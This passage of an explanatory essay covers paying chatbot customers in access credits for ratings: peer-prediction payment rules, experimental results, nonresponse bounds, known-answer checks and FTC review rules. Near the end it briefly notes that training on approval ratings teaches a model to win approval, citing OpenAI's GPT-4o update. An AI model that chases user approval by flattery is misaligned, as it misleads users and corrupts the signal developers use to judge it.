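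Duplicate accounts also weaken the median's protection against steering. In the warmth example, the customer who wants 8 couldn't move the median from 5 by exaggerating. If she opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each, the seven reports are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the median rises to 6. Even when a rule makes honesty the best strategy for someone with one account, someone with several may still gain by exaggerating, so the developer also has to know how many people are behind the accounts.

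## Can customers be paid for honest ratings when nobody knows the right answer?

A developer that can't check a rating can still compare it with what other people said. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules based on this comparison, designed so that each rater does best by being honest as long as the others are honest too. Researchers have proposed more than 25 of these rules. In the 2023 query-credit proposal, Smith and Azose suggest a simple, related method that compares a user's score with the spread of other users' scores.

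Suppose the subscriber with the lease lets the developer show her question and the chatbot's answer to a few other customers. The developer then has several ratings of the same answer and must decide how much to pay for each.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays a rater whenever her rating matches that of another person picked at random. Say that 80% of the chatbot's answers are good, and that anyone who reads an answer carefully judges it correctly 90% of the time, independently of other raters. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

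0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If a developer pays customers for agreeing with each other's ratings, they can all earn the maximum by clicking thumbs-up on every response without reading it. The developer then learns nothing from the ratings.

A rater who expects the others to be honest still has a reason to be honest herself. If she thinks an answer is bad, there is a 65% chance that the other person will click thumbs-down too. But suppose the model improves until 95% of its answers are good. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are bad, and she recognizes 45 of them. She also wrongly dislikes 95 of the 950 good ones. When she thinks an answer is bad, the chance that another honest rater will agree is

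(45 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.1) / 140 = 36%

A false thumbs-up would match 64% of the time, so she would earn less by giving an honest thumbs-down. With raters this accurate, a false thumbs-up earns more whenever over 90% of answers are good.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she earns a reward for agreeing with other buyers, she will keep her complaint to herself.

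Paying for agreement can work well in other settings. In the ESP Game, two strangers look at the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, describe simple schemes like this as a great practical success. The players can choose from thousands of words, so describing the picture is the easiest way to match. Thumbs ratings have only two options, and one of them is usually much more common.

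### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix the problem by having each person rate several answers. For each rating, the developer pays

agreement on an answer both people rated − agreement on two different answers

where agreement is 1 if the two ratings match and 0 if they don't. To calculate the second part, the developer compares the rater's verdict on another answer with the other person's verdict on a third. Raters don't know which of their ratings it will use for which part.

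People who click thumbs-up on everything now earn 1 − 1 = 0, and people who click at random also earn 0 on average. When 80% of answers are good, honest raters give a thumbs-up to 74% of them, and their ratings of different answers match 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). An honest rating then earns 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205 on average. When 95% of answers are good, it earns 0.061.

Even then, an honest thumbs-down is worth giving. It has only a 36% chance of matching on the shared answer, but its chance of matching on a different answer is lower still, at 14%, because thumbs-down ratings are rare. The difference between the two chances is +0.22 for an honest thumbs-down and −0.22 for a false thumbs-up.

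If g is the share of good answers and p is the raters' accuracy, the average payment for an honest rating is

2 × (2p − 1)² × g × (1 − g)

(The formula in the paper omits the first 2, although an earlier line of the same proof gives the figures used here.) The last two terms shrink as the model improves, because raters have less to disagree about. In the earlier effort calculation, a careful rating cost the customer $0.19 more than a careless one. Since careless ratings earn nothing under this rule, the developer has to multiply the payments until honesty earns at least that much:

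| Good answers | Average payment for an honest rating | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.320 | $0.59 |
| 80% | 0.205 | $0.93 |
| 95% | 0.061 | $3.13 |
| 99% | 0.013 | $15 |

The average payment is $0.19 in every row, but the amount a rater can win or lose on each rating grows. At 95%, an honest rater would win $3.13 on about 20% of her ratings, lose $3.13 on about 14% and get nothing for the rest. To a customer, this would look a lot like Yupp's scratch cards.

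Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by behaving differently if the others don't, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The result holds even when raters differ in ability and each answer gets only a few ratings, and the developer can calculate the scores without knowing how many answers are good. Raters could all swap thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but they would have to coordinate to do it and would earn only the same amount. The proof assumes that every answer really is either good or bad and that careful raters judge this better than chance.

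### Treating a rating as a forecast

Miller and colleagues had proposed an earlier solution, which works with a single answer but requires the developer to know more. The developer turns each rating into a forecast of what another rater will say, then pays according to how good the forecast was. When 95% of answers are good, a thumbs-up implies a 90% chance that the next rater will click thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down implies a 64% chance. One way to score the forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

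| Her rating | Other person clicks thumbs-up | Other person clicks thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | −0.11 | −2.26 |
| Thumbs-down | −0.44 | −1.03 |

A rater who thinks the answer is bad has an expected payment of −0.65 if she says so and −0.88 if she clicks thumbs-up. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust that the developer's probabilities are right. The developer can estimate them from past ratings. It can also add a constant to make every payment positive without changing which rating pays best.

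This rule guarantees only that a rater does best by being honest when everyone else is honest. If everyone clicks thumbs-up, each person scores −0.11, compared with an average of −0.38 when everyone is honest. Raters who realize this can all earn more by clicking thumbs-up regardless of the answer.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the probabilities, but asks more of the rater. She gives her own rating and also predicts how other people will rate. Her rating scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

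score = ln(actual share giving that rating / average predicted share)

The average is geometric, and each rater earns a separate score for the accuracy of her prediction. Suppose many people rate one bad answer, and 90% of them click thumbs-down. Honest raters would have predicted about 31.6% on average, because they know that most answers are good. A thumbs-down therefore scores ln(0.9 / 0.316) = 1.05. A rater who dislikes an answer may have misjudged it. Allowing for that, she can still expect about 0.22 for an honest thumbs-down and −0.58 for a false thumbs-up.

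According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, honest rating is the highest-paying equilibrium under the truth serum, but this is guaranteed only with a very large number of raters for each item. They add that a later version works with small groups but pays the most when everyone gives the same rating. Customers who are barely willing to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also unlikely to write down a forecast of other people's ratings.

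### Stars and comparisons

Many products ask for one to five stars, where neighbouring ratings mean nearly the same thing. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can then reward people for blurring their opinions. Take a three-star scale. This invented table gives how often two honest raters produce each pair of ratings for the same answer, minus how often they would by chance:

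| | Other: 1 star | Other: 2 stars | Other: 3 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: 1 star | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Rater: 2 stars | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Rater: 3 stars | −0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 |

If only exact matches count, honest raters earn 0.18, the sum of the diagonal. But if they all report one star whenever their honest rating is one or two, they also earn the two entries of 0.02 beside the diagonal, for a total of 0.22.

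Correlated agreement solves this by counting two ratings as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. Honest raters now also earn 0.22, so they gain nothing by blurring. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and that ignoring the answers always pays less. A strategy that uses the answers but loses some detail, like blurring, can pay as much as honesty. For thumbs ratings, the rule is normally the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

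The researchers looked at 325,523 grades that students in large online courses gave each other's work. Counting only exact matches would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. A developer that doesn't know the table can estimate it from the ratings, but the number of ratings it needs grows with the cube of the number of grades.

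Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which need another rule because different pairs of answers are not interchangeable. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use a third answer, C, to check the rater's choice. Suppose she prefers answer A to answer B. The developer asks one person to compare C with B and another to compare C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A.

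A customer who chooses A over B earns 2 if other customers prefer A to C and C to B. She loses 2 if they prefer B to C and C to A, and otherwise gets nothing. If she chooses B instead, the gains and losses are reversed. With Bradley-Terry scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, the others choose C over B 62% of the time and C over A 38% of the time. She therefore earns 0.49 on average by choosing A and loses 0.49 on average by choosing B.

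If the other two ignore the answers and choose in the same way, any choice she makes earns zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. People might earn more by following different strategies, but they would need complicated coordination. The proof assumes that people share roughly the same ranking and differ only by chance.

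To test the rule, the researchers used 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount by reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had chosen at random. The researchers had selected women of similar age and background who had spent at least five minutes on their rankings, partly to avoid strong differences in taste, but they report that the rule also held up in less carefully chosen groups. Nobody was paid, so the test doesn't show whether the rule would lead people to answer honestly.

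### What people did when the payments were real

Peer prediction did badly in its best-known experiment. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, recruited nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game. Each player secretly got a candy from one of two houses, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. The players then told a clown which candy they had, and the clown paid them based on what they all said. In the games with peer prediction, groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of each other's earlier claims. Their bonus was the average of their rewards and could exceed the $1 they got for taking part.

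The researchers tried four peer-prediction rules from the same family as Miller and colleagues', plus a flat payment:

| Payment rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Honesty pays $0.91 on average; all claiming M&M's pays $1.50 | 46% of groups ended up always claiming M&M's |
| Honesty pays $0.98; all making the same claim pays $1.50, whichever candy it is | 36% of groups ended up always claiming gummy bears |
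| Honesty pays $0.90; all making the same claim is not an equilibrium | No group settled on honesty; 20% of players were honest throughout |
| Honesty pays $0.50; all making the same claim pays $0.15 | No group settled on honesty; 16% of players were honest throughout |
| Flat $0.90 whatever the player claims | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, players coordinated on uniform claims, as the theory predicts. The next two rules removed or penalized uniform claims, and players mostly stopped coordinating on them, but they didn't become honest. Many seem to have tried one strategy after another. Gao and colleagues suggest that payment by peer prediction prompted people to look for a strategy, while people on flat pay told the truth because it was easiest. They conclude that such payments may do harm where honesty takes about as little effort as lying.

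The game made lying easier than it would be for a chatbot's customers. The instructions presented a false claim as acceptable, and the same few people played together round after round. Customers would find it harder to coordinate if the developer matched them at random and didn't show them each other's ratings. The players also got their candy without any effort, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether peer prediction can make people read an answer carefully. It didn't test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule either. But the fourth rule failed even though it shares that rule's main attraction, which is that honesty paid much more than everyone making the same claim.

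Other tests were more encouraging. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports on studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. People paid by their truth-serum scores answered more truthfully, and the scores heavily penalized anyone who claimed to know the invented items. Gao and colleagues also cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum rewarded honesty. In these studies people reported facts about themselves, which is closer to a customer reporting whether she liked an answer than to a stranger judging the answer.

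*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) ran online opinion polls with both peer prediction and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and found that the two performed similarly. Much of the other work on real data has been simulation. For example, *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes) applied several peer prediction rules to three million grades students had already given each other. No published experiment appears to have used peer prediction to pay people for the preferences that train a chatbot, so the evidence for this use still comes from theory, simulations and experiments on other tasks.

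### Questions that only one customer asked

Peer prediction needs other people's ratings of the same conversation for comparison, and usually nobody but the customer sees it. The developer can show it to other customers with her permission, but they would be outside raters, judging an answer to somebody else's question.

The developer therefore loses some of the knowledge that makes customers worth asking. The subscriber knows she wants to leave because her boiler is broken, and she dislikes the answer because it doesn't mention repairs. If she didn't mention the boiler in her question, she can guess that other readers will be satisfied, so she has to give a thumbs-up to match them. Miller and colleagues recognize this problem when a rater knows something extra that helps her predict the next person's opinion. They suggest asking about every aspect that could matter, as a restaurant survey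 asks separately about food, decor and service. The developer could ask the subscriber whether the answer was accurate and whether it was useful to her, and apply peer prediction only to accuracy, but her opinion on usefulness would then have no peer check.

The company could also compare a customer's rating with ratings of answers to similar questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to feedback from similar contexts. Suppose the chatbot satisfies either 90% or 50% of customers on any given topic, with equal probability, and nobody knows which topics are which. Two customers who ask about the same topic agree 66% of the time on average, and two who ask about different topics agree 58% of the time. A rule like Dasgupta and Ghosh's would pay honest customers the difference, an average of 0.08 per rating.

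But this works only while customers are unsure how good the chatbot is on each topic. If the subscriber already knows that it satisfies half the people who ask about leases, her own experience doesn't help her predict what the next person will say, so she no longer has a reason to report it.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends correlated agreement to questions that aren't alike. For each task, the method separately estimates how often each pair of ratings occurs. It can also use links between related questions, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine. A developer could use this method for a fixed set of prompts that many customers rate, but it can't estimate how ratings pair up on a prompt that only one person has rated.

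### Customers with different tastes or a stake in the model

Peer prediction also treats an honest difference of opinion much like a mistake. Suppose 70% of customers like long answers and 30% like short ones, and half of the answers are long. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a customer who prefers short answers agrees with a random customer 30% of the time when they rate the same answer and 50% of the time when they rate different ones. She therefore loses 0.2 per rating if she is honest and gains 0.2 if she pretends to like long answers. A developer that trained a model on the resulting ratings would conclude that everybody likes long answers.

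Miller and colleagues respond by inferring each rater's type from past ratings and allowing for it when predicting other people's ratings. In this example, customers who like short answers would earn 0.5 for honest ratings if the developer compared them only with each other. However, the developer has to learn the types from ratings given before it knew them, when those customers may already have been copying the majority. It could avoid this by paying a flat rate for a first batch of ratings, since flat pay worked well in Gao and colleagues' game.

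The theory also assumes that raters care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude raters with other motives, such as someone who misrates a restaurant to bring it more business. A chatbot's customers do care about the next model, and some may rate strategically to change it. Miller and colleagues suggest making the payments large enough to outweigh such interests. With the $3.13 multiplier for a chatbot whose answers are 95% good, a customer who gives a thumbs-down to an answer she liked loses about $0.22 on average. That is probably far more than the influence of one rating among millions is worth to her.

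A payment that deters one person from rating dishonestly may not deter an organized group. If many customers agree to mark down long answers, their false ratings will match each other, and the rule will pay them for those ratings. The developer can make this harder by choosing whom to compare only after collecting the ratings, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

### Credits that can't go below zero

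Raters can lose money under several of these rules. A developer can't easily charge a customer for an unlucky rating, so it has to adapt those rules.

Ignoring the losses would reward dishonest ratings. If Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule paid 1 for a score of +1 and nothing otherwise, an honest rater would earn 0.20 per rating when 95% of answers are good. She could earn 0.26 by giving a thumbs-down to half of the answers she liked, because her ratings would then match another rater's less often on different answers, where a match counts against her.

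Dasgupta and Ghosh instead add 1 to every score. This keeps payments from going negative and preserves the incentive to be honest, but it pays people who don't read. At 95%, an honest rating would earn 1.061 and a mindless thumbs-up would earn 1, so careful raters would get only 6% more. With the multiplier of $3.13, a program that clicked thumbs-up a thousand times would collect about $3,100. Chen and colleagues also propose adding 1 to the scores from their comparison rule, but those scores can be −2, so the developer would need to add 2.

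A developer could instead add up the scores over many ratings and apply the floor only to the total. After 100 ratings at 95%, honest customers would have about 6 points on average, although roughly one in ten would still be below zero through bad luck. Someone who always clicked thumbs-up would average zero without a floor and about 2 points with one, so the floor would still reward some careless people, but much less than adding 1 to every rating would. Miller and colleagues propose another option, collecting a deposit in advance and returning it with the winnings. Customers could stake credits they had already earned, but many would probably rather not rate at all.

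### Credits that are worth more to some people

The rules can still work when customers value credits differently, provided each customer values every additional credit equally. A subscriber who values $1 of access at $0.10 still does best by being honest if she has read the answer. But to make reading worth her time, she needs ten times as many credits as a programmer who values $1 of access at $1. If the developer sets the multiplier to suit programmers, she will skip the reading.

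Each additional access credit is usually worth less to a customer than the one before, which can make honesty less attractive even if she has read the answer. Under the logarithmic rule above, a thumbs-up can score as low as −2.26, while a thumbs-down never scores below −1.03. A customer who is afraid of running out of credits might therefore choose the thumbs-down even when she liked the answer.

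Miller and colleagues propose paying such people in lottery tickets. The customer's score determines her chance of winning a fixed prize, such as a free month of a better model. A rise from 10% to 11% in her chance is worth as much to her as a rise from 50% to 51%, so she no longer has a reason to play it safe. The lottery gives her no incentive, however, if she doesn't want the prize. They note that experiments have found the method effective but imperfect, and that it works best when people understand it.

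Rewards that arrive in one lump create a different problem. Shnayder and colleagues cite Google Local Guides, which in 2015 gave people points for rating places and, after 200 contributions, a terabyte of online storage then worth $9.99 a month. People had a strong reason to make their 200th contribution and much less reason to make any after it. The scheme also rewarded the number of contributions regardless of quality.

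### Shortcuts that raters can share

A rule that pays for unexpected agreement pays for agreement about anything raters can see. Suppose half of the answers are longer than a page, and everyone clicks thumbs-up on those and thumbs-down on the rest. Two raters will always agree on the same answer and agree half the time on different ones, so each rating earns 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest ratings take longer and earn at most 0.205 in the two main examples. The proof that honesty pays the most doesn't cover this case, because it assumes raters learn nothing about an answer except how good it seems.

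Customers can also have a chatbot do the rating. If they all use the same one and it always gives the same verdict on a given answer, they agree every time. When it gives a thumbs-up to 95% of answers, each rating earns 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095, compared with 0.061 for people who read carefully. Even a customer whose peers are all honest loses nothing by copying a chatbot that judges as accurately as she does. But the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money.

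The developer can respond by running a chatbot on the same answers and comparing raters only on answers that it rated the same way. If the chatbot gave the lease answer a thumbs-up, it must also have given one to the different answers used for comparison. People who copy the chatbot then always agree on different answers as well, so they earn zero. Honest raters still earn something for noticing what the chatbot misses. If the chatbot is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, the average payment for honesty falls from 0.061 to about 0.045. Most of that 0.045 comes from the 14% of answers that the chatbot gave a thumbs-down. On the rest, people have so little left to find that a careful rating earns less than 0.01.

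The same method works for length, but it only catches shortcuts the developer has thought of, and customers may use a different chatbot from the one the developer tests. Shnayder and colleagues mention another remedy, proposed by Gao and others, which is to check a random share of ratings against the truth. That also catches shortcuts nobody anticipated, but it only works on answers whose quality the developer can establish for itself.

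## How should a developer design a programme that pays for ratings with access?

Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The developer wants to know how satisfied they are and to collect comparisons for training a reward model. Each month it picks 2,000 subscribers at random and offers each $2 off their next bill for judging one answer they received that week. Anyone who replies can earn another $10 off by comparing pairs of answers for about 20 minutes. These amounts are invented, and a real developer would have to test them.

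### Whom to ask

An open thumbs button costs almost nothing, but the customers who use it select themselves. A lottery lets the developer choose whom to ask, so customers decide only whether to reply.

Requests may annoy people, but each subscriber would get very few. At 2,000 invitations a month, the average subscriber would get one about every 42 years. If the developer needed more comparisons and invited ten times as many people, the average subscriber would get one about every four years. Sending 2,000 invitations is enough to measure overall satisfaction, because if 1,200 people reply, the ordinary margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

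The developer should sample subscribers at random rather than answers, because it wants to know how many customers are satisfied and a sample of answers would mostly reach heavy users. The developer should also keep the thumbs button, without offering access for using it, because employees can learn from complaints what is going wrong even when they can't tell how often it happens.

The lottery also gives people little reason to open extra accounts. A second account costs $20 a month and has a 1 in 500 chance of an invitation. Even if an invitation were worth $30, the account would earn an average of 6 cents a month. An offer open to everyone would need identity checks to discourage extra accounts as well. The drawback is that the programme leaves out free users, whose accounts cost nothing to open and whose opinions may differ from those of paying users.

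Unlike most access credits, a discount on the bill is worth about the same to light and heavy users. Extra queries would be cheaper to provide but would mainly attract users who reach their query limit. However, a discount on next month's bill is worth nothing to users who are about to cancel, and they are probably among the least satisfied. The developer could instead offer them a partial refund of this month's bill, which is close to paying cash.

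### What a credit for responding can buy

Suppose 60% of the invited subscribers reply and 80% of those are satisfied. Satisfied responders then make up 48% of everyone invited. If none of the silent 40% are satisfied, true approval is 48%, and if all of them are, it is 88%. The same calculation works for any response rate:

| How the developer asks | Share who respond | Approval among them | Possible true approval |
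|---|---|---|---|
| Open button, as in the earlier example | 1.2% | 36% | 0.4% to 99.3% |
| Invitation | 37% | 80% | 30% to 93% |
| Invitation | 60% | 80% | 48% to 88% |
| Invitation | 90% | 80% | 72% to 82% |

These worst-case bounds don't include the ordinary margin of error. Unlike inverse-propensity weighting, they don't require the developer to guess how likely each kind of customer is to respond. The statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to many other problems. Survey designers usually reweight their data as though nonrespondents were missing at random, which is implausible for voluntary surveys, as *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) points out.

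A developer can narrow the range by making an assumption about the silent customers. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), which is about election polls, gives the rule:

width of the range = share who don't respond × uncertainty about their approval

If the developer is confident that between 50% and 90% of silent customers are satisfied, a 60% response rate puts true approval between 68% and 84%. That range is 16 points wide instead of 40, but it may be wrong if the assumption is. Raising the response rate to 90% narrows the range to 10 points without any assumption about silent customers.

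A $2 credit probably won't get 90% of people to reply. When Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon for a review, only 37% wrote one, though these guests had already gone at least a week without doing so. But a developer that asks only 2,000 people can pay some of them much more. Suppose 1,200 reply for $2. The developer then picks at random 200 of the 800 who didn't reply and offers them $20. If 150 of these reply, they can represent three-quarters of the 800, so only 10% of the original sample remains unknown. If overall approval among those who replied is still 80%, approval across the full sample is between 72% and 82%.

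This costs $5,400, compared with $36,000 for paying 1,800 people $20 each. The ordinary margin of error grows a little because each of the 150 now represents several people. Customers may also learn that they can gain by ignoring the first request, although someone invited once every few decades has little chance to use that knowledge.

### What to show

The developer first asks the subscriber about one of the answers she received, picked at random because she might choose the best or the worst if she picked it herself. The developer waits a few days before asking, since people who rate a chatbot immediately often don't know whether its advice worked. By then she may have forgotten the details, so the request has to include the conversation.

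A subscriber can reply that the answer did what she needed, that it didn't, or that she can't tell. With the last option, the subscriber with the lease doesn't have to guess whether a clause would hold up in a dispute. The developer should count "can't tell" as unknown when it works out the bounds. The lottery may pick a conversation about an illness or a divorce, so she must be able to decline, and the developer should count that as unknown too. If it let her substitute a less private conversation, it would never learn how the chatbot handles the sensitive ones.

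To collect ratings for training, the developer shows each customer pairs of answers to compare, because her harshness or leniency affects both answers equally. The developer hides which version of the model wrote each answer and randomizes their order, because she might otherwise favour the new version for being new or the answer on the left because she read it first. When the prompt is one of her own, both answers should be newly generated, because she would recognize one she had seen before. The developer has to pay to generate them, and the customer has to read twice as much as she would to give a single answer a thumbs up or down.

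Some pairs should answer her own prompts, because she knows what she wanted from them. Others have to answer prompts from elsewhere, because the developer needs second opinions and, as explained below, has to hide its tests among them. Using other people's prompts raises a privacy problem, since a stranger's lease may include the stranger's name, address and rent. The developer needs the stranger's permission, as in Smith and Azose's proposal, and should remove personal details and have a person check the result. People will rarely give permission for their most private questions, so staff have to write prompts on those subjects, and their prompts will be less realistic.

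### How to check care

The usual way to check hired raters is to include questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to use such questions to decide who gets a bonus. They conclude that a good test question has an answer nearly everyone would agree on and looks like the rest of the work. To find these questions cheaply, they ran a reward model over pairs of answers and kept the tenth on which it was most certain. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of those pairs. They suggest that human experts then filter the list.

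Staff could check customers' ratings of a chatbot by planting factual errors in some answers. A customer might see a short lease and two answers, one of which cites a clause that isn't in the lease. Such questions are safer than questions of taste, because withholding credits from people who disagreed with the developer's reward model would give customers an incentive to agree with the model it already had.

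Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, the recruitment site. Each person chose the safer of two answers nine times, and two of the nine choices were tests. People who got both tests right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For half the participants the tests looked like ordinary questions, and for the other half they included an instruction to select a particular answer. The table gives people's accuracy on the other seven questions:

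| Type of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised tests separated careful and careless people somewhat better, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment mainly shows that people who fail tests also tend to do worse on other questions. It doesn't show that tests make people more careful, because everyone faced tests and a bonus.

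Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can game a smaller set. Their experiment used only two, and a person who clicked at random would have passed both a quarter of the time. If raters learn to spot the test questions, they can work hard on those and click through everything else. Their test scores then don't measure the quality of the ratings the developer wants.

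A customer can easily spot a test among her own prompts, because she didn't write it. The developer can therefore hide known-answer questions only among other people's prompts, and it needs another way to check how she rates responses to her own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing the rater the same pair of responses twice to see whether she makes the same choice, which requires no right answer. They calculate that on datasets where most preferences are unclear, checking one rater against an expert would take 100 to 500 samples, which is so much expert work that the company might as well have the expert do the rating.

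In this programme, a batch has 40 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's prompts, answer unknown | 10 | Training |
| Other people's prompts, answer known | 10 | Test of care |
| Her own prompts | 15 | Training |
| Repeats of her own pairs, with the sides swapped | 5 | Test of consistency |

She earns the $10 if she gets at least eight of the ten known answers right and makes the same choice on at least four of the five repeats. Someone who clicks at random has a 1% chance of passing, while someone who is right and consistent 95% of the time has a 97% chance. If each pair takes 30 seconds and her time is worth $24 an hour, the batch takes $8 of her time, so by the earlier calculation she is better off being careful than clicking at random. The developer gets 25 usable comparisons for $10, or 40 cents each, compared with Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for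 hired raters. That excludes the cost of writing the tests and generating the answers.

Repeated questions don't catch a customer who always picks the longer answer, because her choices are perfectly consistent. If she did this only on her own prompts, she could save about half the effort and still collect the full credit. The developer can look for people who favour length much more on their own prompts than on the known-answer questions, but some of them may sincerely prefer long answers. A customer could also have a chatbot complete the whole batch. The chatbot would probably pass the known-answer questions easily, especially if the developer had chosen them because another model rated them as clear.

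More tests would help only if the developer also raised the pass mark. In the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, raters who face a fixed pass mark reduce their effort towards the minimum as the number of tests grows, because luck matters less. With 100 known-answer questions and a pass mark of 80, someone who guessed on a fifth of them would still pass about 96% of the time.

The developer could instead pay in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of checks grows, the result approaches what a company could achieve by observing effort directly, and does so faster than with a pass-or-fail bonus. Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its previous size, compared with a little under half for a pass-or-fail bonus. But the pass mark is safer for a small batch, because if the developer paid $1 for each of the ten known answers,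 someone who clicked at random would earn about $5 for a minute's work.

A subscriber who volunteers her opinion may also resent being tested, especially if she takes care and still loses the $10. If 500 careful people completed a batch, about 17 would fail, and more would fail if the repeated pairs were hard to judge. Someone who is consistent only 85% of the time fails the repeats about once in six tries, so the developer should repeat only pairs whose answers clearly differ. It should also say in advance that some questions are tests, and let anyone who fails try a second batch.

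The $2 question about the answer a customer received can't be checked, because nobody else knows whether the answer did what she needed. Some people will click anything to get the $2, but they can't be invited repeatedly. Results on the known-answer questions in the batches give only a rough idea of how common carelessness is, because people who go on to do a batch may be keener than the rest or may want the money more.

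### What triggers the credit

The subscriber gets the same $2 whether she liked the answer, disliked it or couldn't tell, and the developer should tell her this in the invitation. The $10 for the batch depends on her choices only for pairs where the developer knows the right answer or can compare her choice with a repeat.

In the United States, paying for praise can also be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans businesses from giving incentives for consumer reviews on the condition, stated or implied, that they express a particular sentiment, positive or negative. According to FTC staff, a restaurant breaks the rule if it offers a $5 coupon to customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit". Businesses can offer a discount for a review if they don't ask for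 a particular sentiment, but failing to disclose the incentive may still violate the FTC Act.

The rule probably doesn't apply to ratings that only the developer sees. It covers ratings without text as well as written reviews, but its definition of a consumer review includes only those published on a website or platform at least partly dedicated to receiving and displaying them. A trade association asked the FTC to drop the word "published" from the definition, but the commission refused, reasoning that an unpublished review doesn't in itself deceive consumers. So a developer that gave credits only for thumbs-up ratings probably wouldn't break this rule, though the data would be useless. If it then advertised that 95% of its customers approved, it could violate the general law against deception.

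The rule clearly covers app stores because they publish customers' ratings. The app that offered AI credits for a Shopify review could have complied if it gave them for any opinion, but not if it asked for five stars.

It is less clear whether the rule covers votes on public leaderboards. Paying people to vote for a company's model on Arena would be much like buying five-star ratings. But a court might not treat such a vote as a published consumer review, because the voter compares two unnamed models and visitors see a ranking rather than a list of reviews. This part of the rule doesn't prohibit a neutral reward for voting, such as the credits Yupp gave, because the reward doesn't require any particular sentiment.

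Enforcement began slowly. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that the FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025 and brought its first cases in spring 2026, with possible penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. One case was against TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed would make children taller. The FTC alleged that the company had relied partly on reviews from customers who were offered a free product or a discount for a five-star review. Neither of the cases that *Seeing Stars* describes involved a chatbot.

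### What the ratings may be used for

The developer should use the replies to the $2 question only for measurement. Training on them would teach the model to win this kind of approval, so a rise in approval would no longer be independent evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update. Keeping the replies out of training means giving up about 1,350 ratings a month, which is a small loss.

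They can also help the developer choose between versions. If it randomly assigns half of its subscribers to a new version and invites 1,000 from each half to respond, it can compare their satisfaction. But with about 675 replies from each half, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 6 points or more. To detect smaller improvements, it would need to invite more subscribers or ask them to compare the two versions directly.

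The developer can train on the comparisons from the batches if the customers consent. It has to accept some self-selection, since people who spend 20 minutes earning $10 are probably not typical subscribers. It can give the comparisons a low weight alongside hired raters' judgments, or follow Meta's characters team and use customers' reactions only to help select training examples. It shouldn't use customers' ratings to decide whether legal or medical advice is correct, because most customers can't judge that.

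The developer should also write down, before seeing any results, which problems will block a release even if customers prefer the new version. The drawback is that the developer will sometimes hold back a model that its customers would have preferred.
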